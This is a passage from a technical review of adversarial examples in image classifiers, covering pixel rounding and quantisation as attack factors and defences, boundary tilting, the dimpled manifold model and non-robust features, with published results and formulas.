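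The size of the perturbations explains most of this pattern. For randomly chosen labels on ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner report an average 2-norm of 0.96. Their network takes images with 268,203 values, so the typical change to each value is about 0.47 of a level, just under the half level needed to survive rounding. On MNIST, the average 2-norm is 1.76 over 784 values, or about 16 levels each, so rounding hardly matters. Bu and colleagues also point out that Carlini and Wagner based the word "slightly" on MNIST.

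An accidental experiment supports this explanation. The original version of BIM had a 100% success rate both before and after rounding. The version in Foolbox, a popular software package, adds a final step that moves the adversarial image back towards the original until the network only just misclassifies it. With this step, rounding undid 90% of the successes. Nothing else about the attack or the network had changed, so the loss came from reducing the perturbation to the minimum. Rounding shifts each pixel by up to half a level, which can easily move an image that is only just across a boundary back to the correct side. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) also warns that rounding can make a classifier's answer correct again, and that comparisons of minimal perturbations therefore mean little in some cases.

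Some adversarial examples exist only between the pixel values that an 8-bit file can store. MIPVerify is a tool that tries to prove a network robust and returns a counterexample if it can't. It found counterexamples for 42 of 100 digits, but none of them still fooled the network after rounding. The popular reading is true of these examples, but a classifier that reads 8-bit files never receives them, so they can't explain why such classifiers fail.

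Bu and colleagues also built an attack that uses only storable pixel values. It adds whole numbers of levels to an image, uses the classifier's class probabilities rather than gradients to pick the most promising perturbations, and narrows its search around them. In one example, it changed each value in a photograph of a flamingo by at most 20 levels, and after 388 rounds the network classified the image as a hook. The attack succeeded on close to 100% of MNIST and ImageNet images, whether or not the attacker chose the wrong label in advance. It also broke the defence that had won a 2017 competition, with a 100% success rate. Twenty levels is well above the usual limit for colour images, so this is weaker evidence about imperceptible changes than Carlini and Wagner's one-level result. But it shows that an attacker can find adversarial examples without using in-between values at any stage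 of the search.

Rounding matters most when an attacker has to save the images and use them against someone else's model. In *DMS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that it markedly weakened attacks in this setting. They instead round each pixel in the direction that increases the loss, so if raising a pixel increases the loss, 100.4 becomes 101 rather than 100. In tests with ten models and fourteen attack methods, this preserved more of the attacks' strength than ordinary rounding, always rounding up, or cutting off the decimals. Rounding can thus help or hurt an attack depending on whether it agrees with the gradient, as the linear explanation predicts.

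Bu and colleagues cite work by Kurakin, who printed adversarial images and found that a classifier still misclassified them through a smartphone camera. The camera records new values for every pixel, under different light and from a different position, so an attack that needed exact values between two quantisation levels would be unlikely to survive. But photographing an image can also destroy an attack, and later researchers made printed attacks more robust by simulating changes in rotation, brightness and scale during the search.

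### Coarser pixels as a defence

If adversarial examples depended on values between the 256 levels a pixel can take in an image file, rounding every pixel to those levels before the image reaches the network would stop them. Several groups have tried rounding, usually to far fewer than 256 levels, because coarser rounding also removes small changes that a file can store.

*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) gives the best argument for coarse rounding. An attacker who can use real numbers has infinitely many images to choose from, but rounding makes the number finite, and using fewer levels reduces it further. With ε = 8/255 and 256 levels, each value in the image has up to 17 possibilities. With 16 levels, neighbouring levels are 17 steps apart on the 256-level scale, so each value has at most two. The paper combines rounding with training on weak attacks, in the hope that training will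 cover most of the remaining adversarial examples. It acknowledges that an image with too few levels may not contain enough information to be classified. Even two possibilities for each of 3,072 values give up to 2 to the power of 3,072 images, far too many to cover in training.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured how well coarse rounding works against an attacker who knows about it. Following Athalye and colleagues, who had already defeated a similar rounding defence on ImageNet, they replaced the rounding step with a smooth curve when computing gradients. This avoids the gradient masking that had made rounding look effective in earlier tests. The table gives their results for ordinarily trained networks. Each cell shows accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under attack. "Retrained" means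 that Chen and colleagues trained the network further on rounded images.

| Images and attack limit | Levels per value | Not retrained | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 256 | 99.17% / 0.00% | – |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 2 | 98.76% / 75.39% | 99.09% / 80.91% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 256 | 95.01% / 4.20% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 8 | 83.66% / 9.12% | 92.27% / 28.13% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 2 | 38.30% / 18.05% | 80.38% / 46.44% |

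On MNIST, reducing pixels to two levels makes a defenceless network fairly robust with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, using eight levels without retraining raises accuracy under attack by about five percentage points but lowers clean accuracy by about eleven. Retraining helps, but reaching the highest robust accuracy, 46.44%, lowers clean accuracy by nearly 15 points. The attacks in these CIFAR-10 tests were also limited to 2/255, a quarter of the usual size. When Chen and colleagues used the usual 8/255 against an adversarially trained network, rounding raised robust accuracy from 45.50% to at most 47.20%.

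Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how pixel values are distributed. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or close to white. The threshold between the two levels falls in the wide gap between these clusters, so a perturbation of 0.3 rarely carries a pixel across it. In the median image, an attacker can push only about 47 of the 784 pixels to the other level. CIFAR-10 pixels don't cluster this way, so many lie close to a threshold wherever the thresholds are set. Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothes in the same format as the digits, falls in between. Quantising its images to two levels raised robust accuracy from 0% to 38.07% at ε = 0.1 and lowered clean accuracy from 91.18% to 77.18%.

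Rounding also enlarges every change that it doesn't erase. With eight levels, neighbouring levels are about 36 storage steps apart. If pixel values are spread evenly, an attacker who shifts every value by two steps moves only about one in 18 across a rounding threshold, but each of those jumps by 36 steps instead of two. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so about 169 of them jump, and the total change is the same as if all 3,072 had moved by two steps. For a linear classifier, the average effect of the attack is therefore the same as without rounding. The linear explanation can account for the CIFAR-10 results, but the gap reading can't, because no value between the levels reaches the network.

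To test whether a better choice of levels would make the defence work, Chen and colleagues picked the most common colours in the training images and replaced each pixel with the nearest one. On CIFAR-10 with 300 colours, robust accuracy was 7.60% without retraining and 20.50% with it. They see an unavoidable conflict between accuracy, which requires many colours close together, and robustness, which requires few colours far apart. On MNIST, they also proved robustness for some digits by checking every rounded image that an attacker could reach. They could guarantee a correct answer for 96.43% of the digits at ε = 0.1, but only 4.31% at ε = 0.3, mostly because there were too many combinations to check. The robust accuracies in the table therefore remain upper bounds.

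*Defensive Quantization* (2019) still calls coarse rounding an effective defence and cites 2017 work that predates the attacks by Athalye and colleagues.

### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), a group that included Goodfellow, used discrete pixels in *Thermometer Encoding*. They replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones that fills with ones, like a thermometer, as the pixel gets brighter. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They wanted to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples in 2014. Goodfellow (2017) introduced the method in a talk alongside a slide on linear extrapolation.

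In an ordinary network, each unit in the first layer multiplies a pixel's brightness by one weight, so its response to that pixel changes linearly with brightness. With the thermometer code, the unit has a separate weight for each of the ten entries, so its response can rise or fall by any amount from one brightness level to the next. For example, it can rise for medium brightness and fall again for high brightness. With 256 levels, the code would discard no information, because every value of an 8-bit image would have its own pattern.

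Buckman and colleagues combined the encoding with adversarial training. They reported that this raised accuracy under the strongest known attack from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST, and presented evidence that the networks had more nonlinear decision boundaries. If the CIFAR-10 result had held up, it would have been some of the best evidence for the linear explanation, because a change designed to make networks less linear would have made them much more robust.

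Buckman and colleagues' encoding did not hold up against a stronger attack. It turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, which gives no useful gradients, so they had tested it with an attack designed for the encoding. Athalye and colleagues instead replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual slope when computing gradients, but kept the real encoding when classifying. Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255, fell from 50% under the original attack to 0% under the new one. Even at half that ε, the new attack reduced it to 1%. With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in training, which left the network unprepared for a stronger one.

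In the original results, adversarial examples made for a different network lowered the encoded network's accuracy to 67%, while the attack aimed directly at it lowered accuracy only to 80%. An attacker with full knowledge of a network should do at least as well as one without that knowledge, so these results already implied that the direct attack was missing adversarial examples.

The failure of thermometer encoding doesn't refute the linear explanation, because the encoding allows a nonlinear response but does not force one. Training can still give a pixel's ten entries similar weights. The staircase response then follows a straight line, and small changes across many pixels add up much as before. Chen and colleagues note that their argument about clusters also applies here, because thermometer encoding sorts pixel values into levels and CIFAR-10 pixels are often close to a threshold.

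### Quantised networks are a separate matter

Engineers also use "quantisation" to mean storing a network's weights, or the intermediate values it computes, with fewer bits. This saves memory and computation, and it also affects robustness. These effects are easy to confuse with those of quantised pixels, but they occur even when the input image is unchanged.

*Defensive Quantization* reports that reducing a network to 5 bits barely changed its accuracy on clean images but lowered its accuracy under attack by 25.3% in one comparison and 9.2% in another. The explanation resembles the arithmetic for coarse pixels. Rounding inside the network removes small perturbations, but perturbations tend to grow from layer to layer, and rounding enlarges those that are big enough to cross a threshold.

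Other results suggest the opposite. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, trained logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s with weights of different precision. Several models with 5 to 8 bits withstood attacks better than a 32-bit model that had undergone adversarial training, although models with fewer than 4 bits were less accurate. The problem was small and nearly linear, and most of the models started from weights already known to be good, so the result may not apply to deep networks. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) tested several attacks on quantised networks and found that quantisation alone gave poor protection. It also found that rounding intermediate values can cause severe gradient masking, which could make some favourable results in this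 literature look better than they are.

Quantising a network's weights can itself create a security vulnerability. In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues study how an adversary can exploit differences in a network's behaviour before and after quantisation. This is closer to the popular idea of an attack that uses rounding errors, but the errors are in the network's weights, not in the picture.

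### What limited precision can justify

The precision argument still gives a principled lower bound for "imperceptible". A one-level change should not matter because the camera could have recorded either value, and reaching this conclusion doesn't require measuring human eyesight. The argument also supports using the max norm for changes this small. A camera rounds each pixel separately, so rounding can move every pixel by up to one level at once, and the max norm with ε = 1/255 allows exactly these changes.

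However, the bound depends on the file format. Zhu and colleagues note that raw camera files typically use 12 or 14 bits. At 14 bits, one level is about 64 times smaller than at 8 bits, although the picture looks the same to a person. Whether a perturbation larger than one level is acceptable, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 0.25 on MNIST, depends on what people can see and what the pixels mean, not on how the image is stored.

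For such larger changes, Tanay and Griffin call the max norm "a reasonable but arbitrary choice". A change of ε to one pixel in the corner has the same max norm as a change of ε to the whole picture, but a person is much more likely to notice the second. They prefer the 2-norm, which also depends on how many pixels change. They think the choice matters little in practice except for the direction of the attack. Under the 2-norm, the best attack on a linear classifier is proportional to the weights, so it barely changes pixels with weights near zero, unlike the max-norm attack.

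## Decision boundaries that lie close to the data

Tanay and Griffin argue that adversarial examples arise because the decision boundary lies close to the data. Natural images fill only a thin region, called the data manifold, in the space of all possible images. Picking 3,072 pixel values at random produces static, and practically never a horse or a truck. Training and testing check the boundary only where it crosses this region. Elsewhere, the boundary can lie close to the images even when they are all classified correctly, so a small change that moves an image out of the region can also move it across the boundary.

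### A linear classifier without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin first show that linearity is not enough to produce adversarial examples. They made two classes of 100×100 images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is solid black in one class and solid white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on 5,000 images of each class. A linear SVM looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap to the images on either side. The trained SVM classified new images perfectly, with weights near zero on the left half and nearly equal weights on the right.

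An attacker who follows these weights does not change the noise but brightens the whole black half. At the boundary that half is mid-grey, which people also see as halfway between the classes. The same change again makes it white, and the picture is then a genuine member of the other class. Reaching the boundary takes a change of half the brightness range, about 127 storage levels, in each of 5,000 pixels. The effects of small changes do add up across these pixels, as Goodfellow and colleagues said they would, but so does the activation of the unaltered image.

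Tanay and Griffin also doubt that linear digit classifiers have the same problem as deep networks. The perturbations that fool the linear classifiers on MNIST are plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues saw no recognisable link between their classifier's weights and the digits, but Tanay and Griffin think the weights look like an average 3 minus an average 7. By contrast, the perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet looks like fine-grained noise.

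### How a boundary tilts

The data manifold can be pictured as a sheet of paper with red dots on the left half and blue dots on the right, and the decision boundary as a flat blade that cuts through the paper along the line between them. If the blade is upright, a dot 10 cm from the line is also 10 cm from the blade. If the blade tilts around the line until it is 81° from upright, it still cuts the paper along the same line, so every dot stays on the correct side. But the dot is now only 10 × cos 81° = 1.6 cm from the blade, and the shortest route to the blade leads almost straight off the paper.

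To measure the tilt, Tanay and Griffin compare a classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. The deviation angle is the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors. They also define the strength of the adversarial examples. Let i and j be the average images of the two classes, and let m be the mirror image of i on the other side of the boundary. The strength is

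arctan( ‖j − m‖ / ‖i − m‖ )

If m coincides with j, the strength is zero, because an attacker has to turn the average image of one class into that of the other. If the boundary runs very close to i, m is almost the same picture as i and the strength approaches 90°. If the boundary passes through the midpoint between i and j, the strength equals the deviation angle.

Whether tilting causes mistakes depends on how much the images vary in the direction of the tilt. Let z be a direction in which they hardly vary, and u the direction of the classifier's weights before it tilts towards z. At an inclination of θ, the weights are

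w = cos(θ) u + sin(θ) z

If the images don't vary along z at all, tilting multiplies every classification score by the same positive factor. No score changes sign, so no classification changes, but every image is closer to the boundary. If the images do vary along z, and their positions follow bell curves with variances v_u and v_z, then tilting from θ₁ to θ₂ changes this share of the classifications:

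(1/π) × [ arctan(√(v_z/v_u) · tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v_u) · tan θ₁) ]

Tanay and Griffin take variances of 1 and 10⁻⁶, so the square root of their ratio is 0.001, and tilt the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle, or from 9° to 81°. The tangents of these angles are 0.158 and 6.314. Multiplied by 0.001, they have arctangents of about 0.00016 and 0.00631, and the difference divided by π is 0.00196. Only about 0.2% of classifications therefore change, but the distance from a typical image to the boundary falls to about 16% of the original. Tilting to 99% of a right angle would reduce the distance to 1.6% of the original and change about 2% of classifications. The boundary can therefore come very close to the data while few classifications change, but not closer than the data's own small spread along z.

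### Regularisation and overfitting

Tanay and Griffin attribute this tilt in the boundary to overfitting. To test this, they replaced 5% of their half-and-half images with pure noise, so that no classifier could have an expected error rate below 2.5%. With regularisation, an SVM can misclassify some training images in exchange for a wider gap to the rest. Its deviation angle was about 3°, and its adversarial examples were very weak. Without regularisation, the SVM had to classify every training image correctly. It found a direction that happened to separate the noise images, and the angle rose to about 87°. The adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like noise, as they do for deep networks, although the classifier was still linear.

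The same thing happened with handwritten 3s and 7s. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularisation in seven steps, the deviation angle grew from about 4° to 83°. The error rate on new digits was lowest in the middle of the range. At the three weakest settings, the SVM fitted its training data almost perfectly but did worse on new digits, and it relied increasingly on directions in which the digits vary little.

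However, regularisation stopped working when Tanay and Griffin rescaled the images before training. After they gave every pixel the same variance, the best SVM had an error rate of only 1.2% but a deviation angle of about 86°. When they equalised the variance in every direction, the error rate was 1.5%, the angle was almost 90°, and perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸ fooled the classifier. Rescaling magnifies the directions of least variance, so the SVM relied on them heavily. Both classifiers did well on new digits, so a boundary can tilt severely without overfitting in the usual sense. Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear form of tilting caused by overfitting, but they tested only linear classifiers.

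### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) argue that training a deep network first brings the decision boundary close to the whole data manifold and then, more slowly, bends it slightly to one side or the other of each training image.

Suppose the manifold is a horizontal sheet with pictures of cats and guacamole scattered across it, and the boundary is a second sheet that starts above it. The network labels everything below the boundary "cat", so it mislabels the guacamole. Each correction pulls the boundary down at a guacamole picture. Where the boundary starts below the images, corrections at the cat pictures push it up. Most corrections therefore move the boundary towards the images, and it ends up just above the cats and just below the guacamole.

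If cat and guacamole images are mixed together on the sheet, an upright wall between the two classes would need many sharp turns. Shallow dimples are easier to learn, provided that the network's scores change steeply in the vertical direction. Because of this steepness, a small vertical step can change the label from "cat" to "guacamole". The step is roughly perpendicular to the direction from cats to guacamole, so the perturbation doesn't look like guacamole.

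Shamir and colleagues saw both phases in small networks with two or three inputs. For a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, they found that the average distance from test images to the boundary dropped during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated. But the distance was already small before training, so this is only modest evidence that training moves the boundary closer to the images.

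They also attacked networks with perturbations restricted to the manifold or to directions perpendicular to it. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Small changes to the code show which directions lie along the manifold. The table compares the average length of these perturbations with that of unrestricted ones. The "random" column gives the length that would be needed along the manifold if the network were nearly linear and its input gradient pointed in a random direction. This baseline follows from the square-root rule of Fawzi and colleagues.

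| Images | Code length / input values | Along the manifold | Along the manifold, random | Off the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 784 | 364% | 700% | 103% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 / 3,072 | 623% | 490% | 101% |
| ImageNet | 3,584 / 150,528 | 570% | 648% | 102% |

Perturbations that leave the manifold can be much smaller than those that stay on it and still fool these networks. But the on-manifold perturbations need to be larger than the random baseline predicts only on CIFAR-10. Shamir and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how perpendicular the unrestricted perturbations were to the manifold. In a high-dimensional space, almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional manifold, so the experiment doesn't show that networks favour those directions. It does show that networks respond strongly to changes that never occur in natural images and that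 an ideal classifier would ignore.

The two kinds of perturbation also look different. Perturbations off the manifold look like faint noise around the object. The attack along the manifold turned an aeroplane into a bird by colouring it and shortening its wings. On ImageNet, even the perturbations along the manifold were mostly too small to see.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found that adversarial examples also exist on the data manifold. They built one of their datasets by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts by known amounts, so they knew exactly where its manifold was.

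Ordinary PGD attacks moved images off the manifold almost at a right angle, and the point on the manifold closest to the altered image was nearly always the original. But a random change to 784 pixels would also lie almost entirely off a manifold with so few dimensions. Stutz and colleagues then looked for adversarial examples by changing the settings that generate a letter, such as its rotation, instead of its pixels. For handwritten characters, clothes and faces, where no such settings are known, they trained a generator for each class. An altered image counted only if its original class was still the most probable one. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones, and they involved meaningful changes, such as an 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar.

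Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more data, the networks made fewer errors on new images, and attacks that stayed on the manifold succeeded less often. They concluded that these adversarial examples are ordinary test errors, which an attacker finds by searching instead of by chance. The extra data barely changed the success rate of ordinary attacks or, on the face images, the average size of the perturbation they needed. More data should reduce overfitting, so this result counts against Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that overfitting makes deep networks vulnerable.

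Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the enormous range of inputs that networks confidently assign to each class. They argue that leaving the data manifold can't be the full explanation, since Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on it. Shamir and colleagues accept that such examples exist but treat them as a separate kind, much further from the original image. This reply is reasonable, because the subject became famous for tiny, meaningless perturbations.

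Later work also produces adversarial examples on the manifold that people can interpret. Those in *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (2023) can be explained by what the images show. *NatADiff* (2025) generates adversarial examples with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and describes them as similar to natural test errors. In two-dimensional maps of the images, its examples fall between the original class and the target class. This is weak evidence about where they lie, because reducing images to two dimensions distorts the distances between them.

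### Measuring the boundary directly

In the most recent test, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the distance to the boundary in many directions from 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed its label, then the shortest one at a right angle to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly. For an ordinarily trained network, the perturbations became noticeable only after about 50 directions.

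The boundary was usually close between these directions as well, although Paiton and colleagues could include only samples that reached it within the legal pixel range (as few as 40% for the ordinary network). They conclude that adversarial examples are not isolated in the "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues suggested. This fits a boundary that runs alongside the images, but a single tilted plane would not be enough. If all the boundaries were flat, an exact search could find at most nine such directions, one for each wrong class. To stay close in 50 directions, the boundary has to bend around the image, as it does in the dimpled model.

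The findings on adversarial training are harder to reconcile with that model. Shamir and colleagues say that adversarial training deepens the dimples and makes the boundary turn more sharply. Paiton and colleagues found that it moved the boundary further from the images and flattened it, especially near them. Dimples could become both deeper and flatter if they also became much wider. Paiton and colleagues did not estimate the data manifold, so they can't tell which of their directions lead off it. They leave the link to Tanay and Griffin's overfitting to future research.

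### Why training leaves the boundary so close

If the training images never vary in some direction, training does not teach the network to ignore it. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves this, assuming that all the data lie in a flat subspace, like a sheet of paper, and that training adjusts only the network's first layer. Each training step changes a unit's weights by a combination of training images. The images have no component perpendicular to the subspace, so the weights in those directions keep their random starting values.

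These leftover weights make the output change steeply off the sheet. Let d be the number of inputs, ℓ the number of directions off the sheet, m the number of hidden units and k the number of units that are active for the image. With high probability, the off-sheet part of the input gradient has a length of at least

√( kℓ / (2md) )

If half the units are active and half the directions lead off the sheet, this is about 0.35, however large d is. A typical image has length around √d, so as d grows, the perturbation needed for images near the classifier's margin becomes tiny by comparison. Melamed and colleagues also prove that one fixed direction works for every image on the sheet, with only the perturbation's length varying, but this result requires far more off-sheet directions than hidden units. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, it covers networks with fewer than ten hidden units.

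The proof also suggests a remedy: making the leftover weights smaller. Smaller starting weights do this directly, and L2 regularisation shrinks all weights a little at every step. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in a three-layer network, using digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Attacks off the sheet and unrestricted attacks needed larger perturbations, while attacks along the sheet were barely affected. This is good evidence for the mechanism when the data are exactly flat. Real images are only approximately flat. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions contain 95% of the variance. Whether the result extends to curved manifolds is an open problem.

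*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) describes another way that low-variance directions can make a network vulnerable. When the high-variance directions cannot fully separate the classes, the network also needs the low-variance ones, but ordinary gradient methods learn these slowly and badly.

Batch normalisation, a common technique that speeds up training by rescaling the values inside a network, may make tilting worse. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, including Tanay, found that it lowered robustness by double-digit percentages on five datasets (*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, 2019). *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) reports that they attributed the effect to boundary tilting. That would match the SVM tests, in which rescaling the pixels produced a severe tilt, although batch normalisation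 rescales values inside the network and not only its input.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) finds that networks place boundaries close to the data only along directions that help to tell the classes apart, and are insensitive to other directions. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) supports the view that class information in a direction causes the boundary to be close, using experiments that control which image frequencies carry that information. The conflict may come partly from differences in the data. Training can teach a network to ignore directions that contain random noise, whereas in Melamed and colleagues' setting the unused directions contain nothing at all. Weight decay could also remove the initial weights left in unused directions. But if the 2020 finding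 holds for natural images in general, the harmful directions are ones that carry information about the class, and unused directions matter much less.

### A missing piece of the linear explanation

For linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin's account works better as an addition to the linear explanation than as the replacement they present it as. Weights in directions where natural images don't vary have no effect on the differences between those images' scores, but an attacker can change a score by moving an image in those directions. Tilting therefore explains how a classifier can have harmful weights and still be accurate, which the linear derivation leaves open. The linear derivation is still needed to explain why tiny changes to each pixel are enough to exploit those weights.

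Transfer is hard to explain with either proposed cause of tilting. Leftover starting weights are random, so two networks with different starting values should have almost unrelated weak directions, and a perturbation made for one should rarely fool the other. Overfitting doesn't easily explain transfer either, because networks trained on separate images don't share chance patterns. Yet Szegedy and colleagues found transfer both between networks with different starting weights and between networks trained on separate images. Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main open problem for their model and hope that the shape of the image manifold, which all the networks share, will help explain it.

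## Predictive patterns that people do not use

Transfer would be easier to explain if different networks learned the same weakness from their training photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that natural images contain faint patterns that predict the label, even on new images, but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training for accuracy makes a network use any pattern that helps. People don't use these faint ones, so when an attacker reverses them, the picture looks the same to a person but contains patterns that the network has learned to associate with a different class. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a human-centric phenomenon because the perturbation is small only by a standard of similarity that people chose.

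### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the object looks. They scale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

This means that the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A useful feature is also robust if it still predicts the label after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation η for every image:

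average of [ minimum over allowed η of y · f(x + η) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature is useful but non-robust if its ρ is clearly above zero but an attacker can push its average under attack below zero. Suppose furriness is +1 for every cat and −1 for every ship, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. The average falls from 1 to 0.9, so furriness is robust. If a faint texture has an average of 0.2 and the attacker can shift it by 0.5, the average falls to −0.3, and the texture now predicts the wrong class on average. Ordinary training depends only on usefulness, so the network gives weight to both features.

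### Many weak signals

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already used a simple model to show why fragile features can be worth using. Each input has one reliable number and d weak ones. The reliable number equals the label y with 95% probability and −y otherwise. Each weak number follows a normal distribution with mean μy and variance 1, where μ is tiny.

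With d = 10,000 and μ = 0.03, the sign of one weak number matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses the weak numbers is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the reliable number.

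An attacker who may change each number by ε = 2μ = 0.06 can move the mean of the average from 0.03y to −0.03y. The classifier is then right about 0.1% of the time, although each number has changed by only 6% of its normal variation. The same attack can reduce the reliable number from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign.

The linear explanation uses the same arithmetic. Across the 10,000 weak numbers, the class signals add up to 300, while the random variation adds up to only about 100 because it mostly cancels. The attacker's changes all point the same way, so they add up to 600. Adding many small signals therefore makes the classifier both accurate and fragile. As d grows, the μ needed for this accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, and so does the ε needed to defeat the classifier. The 2014 derivation doesn't explain why training produces harmful weights, but this model suggests that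 it does so because they improve accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid the conflict on these data. If a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs is at most δ, its robust accuracy against an attack with ε ≥ 2μ is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. The reliable number is wrong in 5% of inputs, and a classifier can get these right only by following the weak numbers. The attack makes ordinary inputs look just like these exceptions. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the reliable number, which gives 95% accuracy both with and without an attack for any ε below 1.

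Linear classifiers for MNIST digits behave similarly. Tsipras and colleagues found that ordinary training gives weight even to pixels that hardly correlate with the label, while adversarial training gives no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. However, the loss of accuracy is a property of the particular model, not of fragile features in general. Ilyas and colleagues describe another dataset for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still produces a fragile one.

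### Similarity for people and similarity in the data

Suppose the average images of two classes differ by 0.02 along some direction, and images of the same class vary along it with a standard deviation of 0.004. The averages are five standard deviations apart, so this direction alone can classify 99.4% of images correctly. But a perturbation with a 2-norm of only 0.02 can turn a typical image of one class into a typical image of the other along this direction. The difference between the averages is large relative to the variation in the data but tiny in the 2-norm. Ilyas and colleagues show, in a model with two bell-curve classes, that vulnerability comes from this mismatch between the two ways of measuring distance.

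They also work out what adversarial training does in a slightly simplified version of the model. If the images have variance v along some direction, the classifier learns the larger value

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where λ shrinks as the attacker's limit grows. With 1/λ = 0.01, a direction with a variance of 1 is almost unaffected, since the learned value is 1.02. In the example above, v is 0.000016 and the learned value is about 0.0104, or 650 times as large. The classifier treats the direction as much noisier than it is and gives it far less weight. Tanay and Griffin also blame directions in which images hardly vary, but they attribute the classifier's reliance on them to overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues argue that these directions contain real information about the class.

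### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To test whether adversarial perturbations contain such information, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network entirely on images that look mislabelled. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a target class, and used PGD to perturb the image until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. The perturbation had a 2-norm of at most 0.5, or about 2.3 storage levels per value if every value changes equally. They then labelled the image with the target class, so an ordinary-looking picture of a deer might be labelled "dog". They trained a new network on these images in the usual way and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

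With randomly chosen targets, the new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly. A second network, trained with a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one on the list, so that every bird became a "cat" and every deer a "dog", scored 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original images gave 95.3%. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups animal photographs into nine broad classes, random targets gave 87.9%, the fixed rule gave 64.4%, and the original images gave 96.6%.

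The fixed rule is the harder test because the visible objects in the training images all suggest the wrong label. A network that learned what a deer looks like from these images would call an unaltered deer a dog. When Ilyas and colleagues scored the CIFAR-10 network against the shifted labels, it matched only 16.2% of them, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the visible objects. Training on the perturbations should not have helped a new network classify unaltered photographs if they had exploited only accidental flaws in the original network, so this is good evidence against overfitting as the whole explanation. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and obtained 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

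In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the work with replies from the original researchers. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that the perturbations might also contain weak versions of robust features. With random targets, the visible object doesn't predict the label, so a network could learn something from even a slight doglike tint in the images labelled "dog". Goh built a linear classifier using only ten provably robust features. After training on the random-target images, it classified 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test set correctly, a substantial part of the original 63.3%. After training on the fixed-rule images, it scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that the fixed-rule result is better supported and that fragile features plausibly explain most of it.

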